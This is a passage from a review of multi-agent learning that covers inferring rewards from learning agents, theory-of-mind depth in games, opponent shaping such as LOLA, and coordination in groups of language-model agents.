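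Foster and Young reached a similar conclusion in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) by making players slightly uncertain about one another's payoffs. They add a small random amount to each payoff once, before play begins, and each player sees only its own payoffs. In games like matching pennies, at least one player then almost surely fails to learn to predict the other.

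Suppose the matcher gets 1.07 for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails. It is indifferent only if it thinks the mismatcher will play heads with probability exactly 1/2.07, or about 48.3%. With random payoffs, the chance of such a tie is zero. Players who care only about the current round therefore always have one best move, and they make it. If both players learned to predict these moves, both would win nearly every round, which is impossible in a game with one winner per round.

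This result is relevant to many IRL settings, because agents in IRL often don't know one another's payoffs. However, the argument holds only if agents choose without error. Logit players randomise even when one action is better, so both could settle near 50% heads and have correct beliefs about one another.

### Agents that contain their own best responses

Leike and colleagues found a large set of strategies that contains its own best responses. They start with programs that can toss coins and query an oracle, an imaginary device that solves problems no ordinary program can. Each query tests whether a given program will output 1 with probability greater than $p$. The oracle's answer must be correct if the probability is above or below $p$, but may be random if it is exactly $p$.

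Programs can also query the oracle about programs that use it, including themselves. Suppose a program queries whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, then outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer. Any definite answer would be false, so the oracle has to answer by tossing a fair coin, and the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. This program works like the mismatcher that defeats $b$, but the result is a coin toss instead of a contradiction. Leike and colleagues call such an oracle reflective.

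The proof that the set has a grain of truth takes two steps. First, a Bayesian agent's forecast is a weighted average of the programs it considers, and another program with the oracle can compute this average. Second, a program with the oracle can find the best action for any such forecast. If there are two actions with long-run values $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$ between 0 and 1, it considers a program that outputs 1 with probability

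$$\frac{V(\alpha) - V(\beta) + 1}{2}$$

and asks whether this probability is greater than one half. If so, it takes $\alpha$, and otherwise $\beta$. When the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because both actions are optimal. Bayesian agents of this kind can therefore give positive probability to one another's strategies.

No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. Leike and colleagues show that a program can approximate one ever more closely, though we can't tell how close it is at any point. Learning could also be very slow. Under a commonly used prior, a strategy that takes 1,000 bits to describe has weight $w = 2^{-1000}$. The earlier bound then allows as much total error as an agent would accumulate by giving a 50% probability, for 1,000 rounds, to a move that is certain to happen.

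With this grain of truth, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to Bayesian agents that know the repeated game they are playing. If they don't know the game, they may predict one another perfectly and still not reach equilibrium. In one of Leike and colleagues' examples, the matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, while the mismatcher always plays heads. Either could win every round by changing its play. But each starts out almost certain that any change would leave it with nothing forever, so neither tries one and learns that this is false. An observer who assumed a Nash equilibrium would wrongly conclude that the mismatcher likes playing heads for its own sake.

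Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, then draws again, and this randomness makes it explore. If all agents do this in a computable multi-agent environment, the probability that each is playing within $\epsilon$ of a best response tends to one. They still don't generally learn what the others would do in situations that never arise.

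*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends these results to any computable game, including those in which players take turns. Like the 2016 construction, it shows that suitable agents exist in principle, but they are far beyond anything that could run in practice.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), agents predict their own actions as well as their observations. An agent that suspects that its partner runs a similar algorithm can then treat its own choice as evidence about the partner's. Suppose the two play a prisoner's dilemma, and the agent thinks there is a probability $q$ that the partner will make the same choice it does. Cooperating is worth $3q$ and defecting is worth $5 - 4q$, so the agent cooperates if $q$ is above about 71%. An agent playing an ordinary best response would always defect, because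 it treats the partner's choice as independent of its own. The paper proves that idealised agents that reason in the first way can form consistent predictions of one another. An observer who assumed they were playing ordinary best responses could mistake their cooperation for a preference for cooperating.

### What low regret says about rewards

An observer can sometimes infer rewards without waiting for agents to reach equilibrium. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assume only that agents learn well enough to have low regret. Their measure compares an agent's total payoff with what it would have earned by taking one action throughout. Over $T$ rounds, agent $i$ has regret of at most $\epsilon$ if, for every fixed action $a'$,

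$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} U_i(a_{i,t}, a_{-i,t}) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} U_i(a', a_{-i,t}) - \epsilon$$

where $U_i$ is the agent's payoff. The agents must understand the rules, but the observer doesn't need to know their learning algorithms or assume that they have correct beliefs.

The agent from the first section hunted hare with its partner for fifty rounds and then stag for fifty. If a stag is worth $v$, the agent earned an average of $(3 + v)/2$ per round. Always hunting hare would have earned 3, and always hunting stag would have earned $v/2$. The agent therefore has no regret as long as $v$ is at least 3. This range includes the true value of 4, but also the mistaken estimate of 6 that came from pooling all the rounds.

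The measure keeps the other agents' recorded actions fixed, which can be misleading if they react to what the agent does. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a patient agent does best to cooperate every time with a partner who copies its last move. The partner's recorded moves are then all cooperative, and defecting against them would have earned the agent 5 per round instead of 3. An observer who assumed zero regret would wrongly conclude that defecting against a cooperator is worth no more than 3 to the agent.

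Nekipelov and colleagues apply the method to search advertising, where advertisers bid for places beside search results and pay when someone clicks. The unknown reward is the value $v$ of a click. For each alternative bid $b'$, the observer works out how many more clicks the advertiser would have received, $\Delta P(b')$, and how much more it would have paid, $\Delta C(b')$. The values that fit satisfy

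$$v\,\Delta P(b') \leq \Delta C(b') + \epsilon$$

for every $b'$. Suppose that a higher bid would have brought 4 more clicks a day for \$12 more, and a lower one 4 fewer clicks for \$6 less. With zero regret, a click is worth between \$1.50 and \$3. If the advertiser may have lost up to \$2 a day through regret, the range widens to between \$1 and \$3.50.

Under mild smoothness conditions, the error in the estimated set of values and regrets shrinks at a rate of $(\log N / N)^{1/3}$, where $N$ is the number of auctions sampled. This is only slightly slower than the $N^{-1/3}$ rate of methods that assume equilibrium in the same setting.

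Nekipelov and colleagues tried this on a week of data from nine accounts that changed their bids often on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Each account had many listings, with a separate bid for each. For each listing, they inferred the value of a click by finding the value that minimized regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned. About 30% of the listings in each account had almost no regret or negative regret, the latter meaning the changing bids did better than any fixed bid would have. Regret for the rest was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40%. Bids averaged around 60% of the inferred value.

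Nekipelov and colleagues interpret high regret as a sign that the advertiser was still learning. But an advertiser that loses 40% of its possible gains doesn't fit the low-regret assumption well, so the values inferred for those listings are less trustworthy. The true values are unknown, and regret would also appear high if a click's value changed during the week or the advertiser was pursuing something other than profit.

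*An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) applied the same idea to 120 bidders in a controlled auction experiment. For all but one bidder, a single value had the least regret, but that value can still be wrong if the bidder had reasons to bid that the model leaves out. *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (2019) uses the low-regret assumption to predict agents' responses, including future bids.

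### Low regret in games with many stages

In a repeated single-round game, if every agent's regret shrinks to zero, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no agent would gain by committing in advance to one action. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) explains that this result is harder to extend to nonzero-sum Markov games because a different policy would have led to different states, and the other agents' policies in those states keep changing as they learn.

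Yorulmaz and colleagues prove that, under a standard conjecture about PPAD, no polynomial-time algorithm lets independent learners reach such an equilibrium to high accuracy in general. The error of their own algorithm shrinks as $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$ after $T$ plays of a game with $H$ stages. Halving the error bound takes about 2.5 times as many plays in a one-stage game and about 1,300 times as many in a ten-stage game. Agents may learn much faster in ordinary games, but an observer who assumes low regret in a game with many stages may be assuming more learning than was possible.

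### What improvement reveals

An observer who knows more about how an agent learns can get more from the changes in its behaviour. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, assume that the agent makes soft policy improvements. At each step, the agent works out the long-run value of every action under its current policy $\pi_1$, including a bonus for randomness. Its next policy, $\pi_2$, is a logit response to those values. Two consecutive policies then determine a reward that explains the change:

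$$\hat{R}(s,a) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \pi_2(a \mid s) + \frac{\gamma}{\lambda}\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_1(\cdot \mid s') \,\|\, \pi_2(\cdot \mid s')\big)$$

The first term reflects the long-run value of the action, and the second corrects for what comes afterwards. If the agent has stopped learning, the two policies are the same, so the second term is zero and the formula gives the reward inferred from settled logit play. In theory, then, one step of learning reveals as much as a settled policy does, though it doesn't remove the shaping term.

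Observing a learner has a practical advantage, because a beginner tries actions that an expert avoids. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, give the example of a racing driver learning a new circuit. The driver makes early mistakes that lead to dangerous places, then learns to avoid them on later laps. Someone who watched the driver only after training might never see those places.

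Jacq and colleagues tested whether an observer could use the reward it recovered to outperform the learner it watched. On a small grid with known policies, the learner had improved only once, from −19.7 to 0.72, and the observer reached the best possible score, 5.68. In a harder test, the observer had only 1,000 recorded actions per step and assumed the wrong degree of randomness. Some of the learners in that test also did not use soft policy improvement.

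| How the learner improved | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps between a uniform and the optimal policy | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer also did better than the learner in three of four simulated robot tasks. The exception was Hopper, in which a one-legged robot has to hop forward. On a scale where the learner's first observed policy scores 0 and its last scores 1, the observer scored −0.99. Jacq and colleagues suggest that the robot fell over so often early in training that the observer inferred that lying on the ground was rewarding.

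Their method assumes that the learner keeps getting better. Ramponi and colleagues drop this assumption, because people and many algorithms sometimes get worse while learning. They assume instead that each change in the learner's policy parameters $\theta$ follows the gradient of its expected reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights $\omega$, then

$$\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t = \alpha_t\, \nabla_\theta\psi(\theta_t)\;\omega$$

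where $\psi(\theta)$ is the expected discounted total of each feature, and the learning rate $\alpha_t$ sets the size of the step. Each observed change gives a set of linear equations in $\omega$, which the observer solves by least squares. The solution is unique if no combination of features drops out of every equation.

Suppose a hunter chooses stag with probability $1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$, starts at 50%, and has a learning rate of 1. The partner chooses stag 90% of the time. If a stag is worth 4 and a hare is worth 3, the gradient is $0.25 \times (0.9 \times 4 - 3) = 0.15$, so the hunter moves to about 53.7%. An observer who sees this change and knows everything except the stag's value can calculate that it is 4.

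If the learning rate is unknown too, doubling the reward and halving the learning rate gives the same policy change, so the observer learns only the relative sizes of the weights. Once the learner reaches an optimum, the gradient is zero and its policy stops changing, so further steps give no new evidence about the reward. Observing more learning steps before then reduces some of the error in the estimate, but the rest shrinks only with more recordings of each policy.

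In Ramponi and colleagues' grid experiment, their method recovered the weights of all four kinds of learner tested, including three that did not use gradient steps. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on the gradient learner and needed more steps for two of the others. Ramponi and colleagues also recovered a useful reward for Hopper. The Hopper comparison is less even because they described the reward with a few well-chosen features, whereas Jacq and colleagues' method had to learn it with a neural network.

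### Several learners at once

The methods of Jacq and colleagues, Ramponi and colleagues, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) all cover one learner in an environment whose rules stay the same. The 2024 paper also assumes that the learner takes small gradient steps at a known rate. Jacq and colleagues introduce their problem with a girl who learns a board game by playing against her grandfather. If he adapted to her as she improved, part of the change in her play would be a response to him, which their method cannot represent.

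Suppose the partner of the hunter learning by gradient steps is learning too. The partner hunted stag 90% of the time when the hunter made the change, but only 60% of the time on average over the whole record. An observer who uses the average solves $0.25 \times (0.6v - 3) = 0.15$ and gets a stag value of 6 instead of 4. An observer who tracks both hunters' policies at each step can avoid this error.

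The low-regret method works for any number of learners, because it compares each agent's payoff with what that agent would have earned by acting differently, given what the others actually did in each round. It also gives a separate set of rewards for each agent.

*Multi-Agent Learning from Learners* (Caliskan, Chini and Maghsudi, 2023) extends the approach of Jacq and colleagues to several agents learning at the same time in a nonzero-sum Markov game. Without assuming any equilibrium, the observer estimates each agent's current policy from the recorded trajectories and then infers the rewards that would explain how the policies are changing. In tests, the recovered rewards correlated strongly with the true ones.

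Caliskan and colleagues intend the method for agents inside the game as well as outside observers. An agent can use the rewards it has inferred to predict the others' next policies. This avoids much of the circularity in matching pennies, because the agent assumes a rule for how the others learn and only has to infer their rewards.

The guarantee holds if all the agents learn by a multi-agent form of soft policy iteration. But some agents also choose their actions to influence what others learn. For example, a hunter might hunt stag at a loss for several rounds to persuade a wary partner to join in. An observer who assumed the hunter was only improving its own policy would overestimate how much the hunter values stag.

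## What behaviour emerges when agents model one another?

The matching pennies players in the last section repeated the same cycle every four rounds, although neither was rewarded for cycling. Each player expected the other to repeat its last move, but the same cycle can arise without such modelling. If the players started from the same first round and each kept its move after a win and changed it after a loss, they would make exactly the same moves.

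To show that modelling caused an emergent pattern like this cycle, an experimenter has to run the same agents with the same rewards, and either remove their models of one another or change how deeply they reason. The result also depends on what replaces the modelling. The matching pennies players still cycle when they follow the win-and-loss rule, so modelling isn't essential to the cycle. If they chose at random instead, the cycle would disappear, and modelling would wrongly seem essential.

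### Cycles and clusters

In *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning*, Frey and Goldstone (2013) studied cycles in groups of people playing the Mod Game. Each player picks one of 24 numbers arranged in a circle, so that 1 counts as one above 24, and earns a point for every other player whose number is exactly one lower. Nobody loses points. In the only Nash equilibrium for the group sizes tested, everyone picks at random. Frey and Goldstone had 123 students play 200 rounds in 22 groups of two to ten, with six seconds for each choice. Some groups played a mirror-image version that rewarded picking the number one below another player's.

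Most groups bunched together and moved round the circle instead of playing randomly. Each player's choice was about 4.7 places ahead of their previous one, so a lap took about five rounds. They also earned more than random players would have. Frey and Goldstone explain these jumps by recursive reasoning. If the others are going to repeat their last number, the best choice is one place ahead of them. If the others have worked this out too, the best choice is two places ahead, and so on.

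The number of reasoning steps behind a hop of 4.7 places is less clear, because it depends on how many places count as one step. Frey and Goldstone count two places per step, which gives about 2.35 steps, in line with other experiments. Counting one place per step follows the scoring rule more directly but gives nearly five steps, more than people usually take. Hops also grew by 1.7 places over the session, and one group sped up so much that by the end it appeared to be rotating backwards.

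Frey and Goldstone (2015), in *Cognitive mechanisms for human flocking dynamics*, found similar behaviour in 83 people who played the Mod Game in 28 groups of two to seven. The average hop was 2.2 places. Groups also clustered and hopped in a version played on an endless number line. When the experimenters added an option that gave this version a Nash equilibrium, players deliberately chose that option in less than 1% of rounds.

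Hop sizes varied a lot between groups but became more alike within each group over time. When Frey and Goldstone reshuffled the players into artificial groups, this pattern disappeared. They conclude that how many steps ahead people think in a repeated game is partly a group norm. Someone who would otherwise think one step ahead may learn to think three ahead among deeper reasoners, while a deep reasoner may learn to think fewer steps ahead.

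However, neither experiment removed the players' models of one another. Some groups' hops would have needed up to ten steps of reasoning, yet players answered just as quickly however far they hopped. Frey and Goldstone acknowledge that a player could produce the same hops by adding a fixed amount to the last choice. They suggest that people may use this shortcut while thinking that everyone else reasons recursively. If so, the recursive reasoning doesn't generate the choices.

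Groups can cycle even when their members don't model one another. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014), 360 students played rock-paper-scissors in 60 groups of six. In each of 300 rounds, the experimenters paired the members of a group at random. A tie paid 1, a loss paid nothing, and the payoff for a win differed between groups. Each player chose the three moves about equally often, as in the Nash equilibrium. But the groups drifted slowly from slightly too much rock to slightly too much paper, then scissors, then rock again.

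Wang and colleagues explained the drift with a rule that uses only a player's last move and whether it won, lost or tied. They estimated from the data how often players kept or changed their move after each result, then calculated how fast groups following this rule would cycle.

| Payoff for a win | Observed cycles per 100 rounds | Cycles predicted by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
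| 2 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

A rule based only on the player's last move, without the result, predicted almost no cycling. So players did affect one another, but they didn't need to anticipate anyone to produce a cycle. A cycle on its own is therefore poor evidence of theory of mind. The students could still have been thinking about their opponents despite the simpler rule's success, because people who do so might also change their move more often after a loss.

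### Outwitting an opponent

In a simulation, an experimenter can vary an agent's depth of reasoning while holding everything else fixed. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) did this in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, using four competitive games. Agents that reasoned one or two steps deep clearly outperformed shallower opponents, but a third step added little.

Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, tested depths from 0 to 4 in every pairing. A depth-0 agent learns how often its opponent makes each move. A depth-1 agent assumes that its opponent learns this way and tries to infer what that opponent currently believes. Deeper agents must also infer their opponent's depth, considering only depths below their own. All the agents make logit choices. Devaine and colleagues ran each pairing 500 times and compared the agents after 512 rounds.

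In hide and seek, which has the structure of matching pennies, the deeper agent always outscored the shallower one. A depth-0 agent was almost always wrong about a depth-1 opponent's next move, while the depth-1 agent predicted the depth-0 agent's moves very well. But the deeper agent's advantage shrank as the difference in depth grew. Devaine and colleagues attribute this to the deeper agent having more to infer. A depth-4 agent facing a depth-0 opponent has to rule out several more complicated explanations of the opponent's moves that a depth-1 agent doesn't consider.

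Devaine and colleagues also simulated evolution, with the more successful types becoming more common. When all the interactions were competitive, depth-4 agents replaced every other type. The population as a whole gained nothing, because the game is zero-sum. Two depth-4 agents predict each other no better than by guessing, and they win equally often on average, just as two depth-0 agents do.

They then added agents that always play the Nash equilibrium and reinforcement learners that learn only which of their own actions are rewarded. Equilibrium players never survived in the long run, and reinforcement learners survived only when games were very short. Modelling an opponent was therefore better than either simpler strategy in long competitive games.

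### Deception and mistrust

When agents have private information, they can try to mislead opponents who model them. Suppose half the buyers of a house are keen and value it at 10, while the rest value it at 4. The seller can ask for 9 or 3, and has no other use for the house. If buyers are honest about their interest, a seller who believes them can ask keen buyers for 9 and the rest for 3. If keen buyers pretend to be uninterested, a trusting seller asks everyone for 3. A sceptical seller ignores what buyers say and always asks for 9, so only keen buyers buy.

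| Seller's average income | Buyers are honest | Keen buyers feign disinterest |
|---|---|---|
| Seller believes buyers | 6 | 3 |
| Seller ignores what buyers say | 4.5 | 4.5 |

In level-k terms, a trusting seller doesn't reason about why the buyer is speaking, a deceptive buyer exploits that trust, and a sceptical seller expects the deception. Being sceptical earns the seller 1.5 against deceptive buyers but loses the same amount against honest ones. Honest buyers who value the house at 4 also lose, because they can no longer convince the seller to lower the price.

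In *Between Prudence and Paranoia*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) simulated agents that reason about one another to different depths. They found that deeper reasoning can help agents deceive others and be reasonably sceptical of deception. But agents that reasoned too deeply for their partner became paranoid and lost both trust and reward.

Level-k agents are prone to this mistake because they treat their opponent's level as certain. The ability to learn an opponent's depth doesn't always help. When two equally deep agents played hide and seek in Devaine and colleagues' simulations, each almost always concluded that the other was as deep as its model allowed. This was the closest they could get to the truth, since neither could represent an opponent as deep as itself. In the house sale, the seller would make a costly mistake if it drew the same conclusion about an honest buyer.

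### When depth helps agents coordinate

Depth matters less when agents want to coordinate. Devaine and colleagues used battle of the sexes, a game in which two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. Two depth-0 agents failed to coordinate, as did two depth-1 agents, while pairs of different depths did well. Being less sophisticated than one's partner was no handicap, and depth-1 agents with deeper partners did best. Going beyond depth 2 did not help.

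Two depth-2 agents also coordinated well, because they usually behaved like a pair of different depths. Neither could believe that the other was depth 2, so each had to decide whether its partner was depth 0 or depth 1, and they usually reached opposite conclusions. When all interactions were of this kind, evolution produced a mixture of depths 1 and 2. Devaine and colleagues conclude that the limits of human theory of mind don't have to come from the biological cost of a larger brain. However, they tested only two games, and they acknowledge that the choice of depth-0 behaviour is somewhat arbitrary.

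In *Cognitive hierarchy theory and two-person games*, Gracia-Lázaro, Floría and Moreno (2016) show that in a single round of the stag hunt, every agent above level 0 makes the same choice, however deeply it reasons, if agents choose without error. If hunting hare is better against a random partner, level-1 agents all hunt hare, which gives level-2 agents even more reason to do so, and the same argument applies to each higher level. With the payoffs used here, all agents above level 0 hunt hare, but they would all hunt stag if a stag were worth 7.

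Depth of reasoning does matter in the snowdrift game, where it is best to do the opposite of the other player. Swapping the payoffs of 0 and 1 in the prisoner's dilemma produces such a game, in which an agent earns 1 by cooperating with a defector and nothing if both defect. An agent should then cooperate only if it thinks that fewer than a third of the others will. In a cognitive hierarchy with an average level of 1.5, level-1 agents expect half the others to cooperate, so they defect. Level-2 agents expect 20% to cooperate, so they cooperate. Level-3 agents expect 45%, so they defect. These choices differ because each agent responds to what it thinks the levels below will do, not because deeper agents are more or less cooperative by nature.

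*Game Theory of Mind* found that depth can also change the outcome of a stag hunt played over many moves. Two simulated hunters moved along a line of 16 positions, with a rabbit at one and a stag at another. The least sophisticated hunters assumed that their partner moved without any goal, and the deeper types built on this assumption as in the level-k model. With the same payoffs, the shallow hunters ended up at the rabbit and the deep ones at the stag.

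The difference from the single-round game is probably because the hunters can see and influence each other. A shallow hunter goes after the stag only if its partner is already in a good position. A hunter that knows this can move towards the stag first to make the hunt worthwhile for its partner. *Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination* reports a similar shift in simulated hunters whose attitudes to risk follow a psychological model. With one extra step of reasoning, these hunters would wait by the stag even when their partner was far away.

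Only the depth of reasoning changed in these simulations, so the differences in behaviour can be attributed to it. The evidence from people is weaker. *Game Theory of Mind* reports an experiment in which six people played 240 rounds in total with computer partners that either reasoned shallowly and competed or reasoned deeply and cooperated. A model in which the players kept updating their view of the partner fitted the data better than one in which they followed a fixed policy. This suggests that the players were modelling their partners, but the experiment did not test whether they would cooperate less if they were unable to do so.

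The analysis estimated that the players could allow for partners up to level 5. This is weak evidence about the limits of human reasoning, because the deepest computer partner was level 5. Very deep policies are also hard to tell apart by observing behaviour. In the simulated stag hunt, the hunters' estimates of long-run value were nearly identical from the fourth level upwards.

The paper also shows that hunters who don't model each other can settle on the same behaviour as those who do, if their rewards include some concern for their partner. The two explanations differ in what they predict before play settles, since a hunter with theory of mind changes strategy as it learns about its partner, while one that only cares about its partner's rewards follows the same policy throughout.

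### Cooperation when defecting pays

In the stag hunt, a selfish hunter who expects cooperation wants to cooperate as well. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player wants to defect even when expecting cooperation. Devaine and colleagues note that their agents defect at every depth, even when the game is repeated. The agents get better at predicting their partners, but don't consider how their own choices will affect what their partners do in later rounds.

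Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent that cares about others according to what it believes about them. They call it the Bayesian Reciprocator. If $R_j$ is the payoff to agent $j$, then agent $i$ maximises

$$U_i = R_i + \sum_{j \neq i} B_{ij}\, R_j$$

where $B_{ij}$ is the probability that $i$ gives to $j$ being a Reciprocator too. Suppose an agent can pay 1 to give its partner 3. A Reciprocator will do so if $3B_{ij}$ is greater than 1, meaning it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the partner is also a Reciprocator.

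The Reciprocator starts by assuming a 50% chance that its partner is also a Reciprocator, and splits the rest equally between the other types. Suppose these are a selfish type and an unconditional altruist, and that agents choose the wrong action by accident 2.5% of the time, as in most of the simulations. If the partner refuses to help at the first opportunity, the Reciprocator's belief that its partner is a Reciprocator falls to about 2%, and it stops helping. If the partner helps once and then refuses, the belief is 50%, because the refusal could plausibly be an accident. The Reciprocator therefore forgives the refusal without having a separate rule for forgiveness.

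A refusal could also come from a Reciprocator who mistrusts its partner. To recognise this, each agent needs to know what the other believes about it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid an endless nesting of beliefs about beliefs by assuming that what both agents have seen is common knowledge, so each can work out what the other believes.

They simulated evolution in populations of ten, in which each interaction had different payoffs. Reciprocators became the most common type once pairs interacted at least three times. With nine interactions, they stayed ahead of selfish agents as long as the error rate was below 30%. Cooperation could even evolve among agents who never met the same partner twice, as long as everyone could see enough of their interactions.

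These simulations come close to the comparison needed to show that modelling matters. A Reciprocator whose belief was stuck at 0 would behave like the selfish agent, and one whose belief was stuck at 1 would behave like the altruist. Reciprocators did better than both, so updating beliefs was useful. But the belief also determines how much the agent cares about others. An experimenter can't remove the modelling without also changing the agent's goals, so the simulations test the two together rather than theory of mind alone.

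The selfish agents in the main simulations were also fairly easy opponents, because they chose whatever gave them the highest payoff in the current interaction and never pretended to be Reciprocators to exploit their partners later. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that Reciprocators would detect such a pretender after a few defections. Detection would offer less protection against an agent who cooperated until the end and defected only on the most valuable occasion.

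In separate simulations, the Reciprocators competed in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against simple rules such as copying the partner's last move. When games were long and errors were rare, cooperation evolved without any Reciprocators, so theory of mind wasn't necessary for reciprocity. One successful rule was win-stay, lose-shift, which also reproduces the cycle in matching pennies. Theory of mind did make reciprocity more robust, however. The simple cooperative rules broke down once errors exceeded 10%, whereas Reciprocators still did best at two to three times that rate.

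*Evolution of a theory of mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024) studied how reasoning evolves in the centipede game. Limited reasoning about others flourished in a finite population, provided that agents sometimes made reasoning mistakes.

### Learning that anticipates learning

Selfish agents can also learn to cooperate if they consider how their behaviour will change what their partner learns. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2018) introduced a method for this in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, usually called LOLA. In ordinary gradient learning, agent 1 adjusts its policy parameters $\theta_1$ in whatever direction raises its expected reward $V_1$, and treats the other agent's parameters $\theta_2$ as fixed. A LOLA agent assumes that the other agent is about to take a learning step of its own, $\eta\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$, and allows for the effect of that step:

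$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \alpha\Big(\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1 + \eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2\big)\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is agent 1's learning rate. The first term in the brackets is the ordinary gradient. The second is the effect of agent 1's policy on the direction in which agent 2 learns, multiplied by how much agent 1 gains when agent 2 changes in that direction.

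Consider the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. The partner cooperates with probability $y$ in every round. If the partner cooperated in the last round, the agent returns the favour with probability $r$, and otherwise it defects. Over a long game, their average payoffs are

$$V_1 = 1 + 4y - ry - ry^2, \qquad V_2 = 1 - y + 4ry - ry^2$$

Suppose both probabilities start at one half. The ordinary gradient for $r$ is −0.75, because returning favours reduces the agent's immediate payoff, so an ordinary learner returns fewer of them. Once $r$ drops below a third, a partner at $y = 0.5$ does better by cooperating less, and both move towards mutual defection.

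The LOLA agent also accounts for how its reciprocity affects the partner's learning. At the starting point, returning more favours raises the partner's incentive to cooperate at a rate of 3, and the agent gains from the partner's cooperation at a rate of 3, so the extra term in the agent's gradient is $9\eta$, where $\eta$ is the partner's learning rate. If $\eta = 0.1$, this term adds 0.9 and brings the total gradient to +0.15. The agent then learns to return more favours, and the partner learns to cooperate more. If $\eta = 0.05$, the extra term is too small and the agent still learns to defect.

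Foerster and colleagues found that two LOLA agents, which model each other's learning, learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma by copying each other's moves, much as tit-for-tat does, whereas two ordinary learners did not. The LOLA agents had no reward for reciprocity and no prior knowledge of tit-for-tat. Setting $\eta$ to zero removes an agent's model of its partner's learning without changing its reward, so this comparison is a clean test of whether that model causes the cooperation.

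Each LOLA agent assumes that the other is an ordinary learner. This is false when both use LOLA, just as two level-1 agents are wrong to think each other level 0. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) showed that LOLA agents can be "arrogant", meaning that they may push for changes the other agent will not make. This can stop the pair from settling into an equilibrium. The paper's method keeps some of LOLA's influence on the other learner and guarantees convergence to equilibria from nearby starting points.

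Anticipating a partner's learning doesn't always lead to mutual cooperation either. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) trained agents to influence others over many learning steps instead of one. Two such agents cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Against ordinary learners, however, agents trained this way learned extortion, rewarding their partners just enough to keep them cooperating while taking most of the gains. The outcome therefore depends as much on the partner's ability to respond as on how deeply the agent models its partner.

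Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) made the approach more practical in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. Their agents use long records of past play to infer how others are learning, without the second derivatives that LOLA needs. These agents also learned to cooperate in standard social dilemmas.

### Groups of language models

Experimenters can try to change how language-model agents model one another by changing the prompt. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested groups of ten agents on a guessing task. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know the size of the group or the others' guesses, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

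This task is hard when all the agents respond in the same way. Suppose the target is 100 and all ten agents guess 12. The total is 120, so each agent lowers its guess by 4. The total is now 80, so each raises its guess by 4, and the total returns to 120. If only five agents had lowered their guesses, the total would have been 100. The agents need to respond differently from one another while still working towards the same total.

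Riedl randomly assigned groups of agents to three conditions. Agents in the first had only the task, those in the second also had their own personas, and those in the third had personas and an instruction to "think about what other agents might do". According to the review of these results in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), the agents with the extra instruction showed goal-directed complementarity, meaning that their guesses fitted together in a way that served the shared goal.

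To detect this, Riedl measured synergy, which is information that several agents' choices provide together but none provides alone. For instance, knowing whether one of two numbers is odd doesn't tell you whether their sum is odd, but knowing it for both does. Synergy alone wasn't enough to improve performance, which improved only when the agents in a group were both different from one another and sufficiently integrated.

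The 2026 paper goes further, describing the instruction as a control parameter that moves the group from a "chaotic regime" into a stable one, based on the amount of information that sets of three agents share, relative to the unpredictability of the group's total. The measure shows a change in the group's stability, but "control parameter" seems too strong for a sentence that is either in the prompt or not. To find out whether there is a transition, an experimenter would need to gradually vary how much the agents reason about others.

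Random assignment makes this better causal evidence than the experiments on human cycles, since the instruction must have caused the difference on average. It is less certain what the instruction changed. An instruction to think about others is also an instruction to think more, and none of the three conditions included an instruction to think harder about the task without mentioning others. The agents may have produced more varied guesses without forming a useful model of any other agent. The newest models may respond differently from those Riedl tested, such as GPT-4.1.

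### Beyond two agents

Most comparisons that isolate the effect of agents modelling one another involve only two agents. Experiments on larger groups tend either not to vary the modelling or to vary something else at the same time.

| Pattern | Largest group | Did anyone vary the modelling alone? | What else can produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles and clustering | 10 people | No | Simple reactions to the last round |
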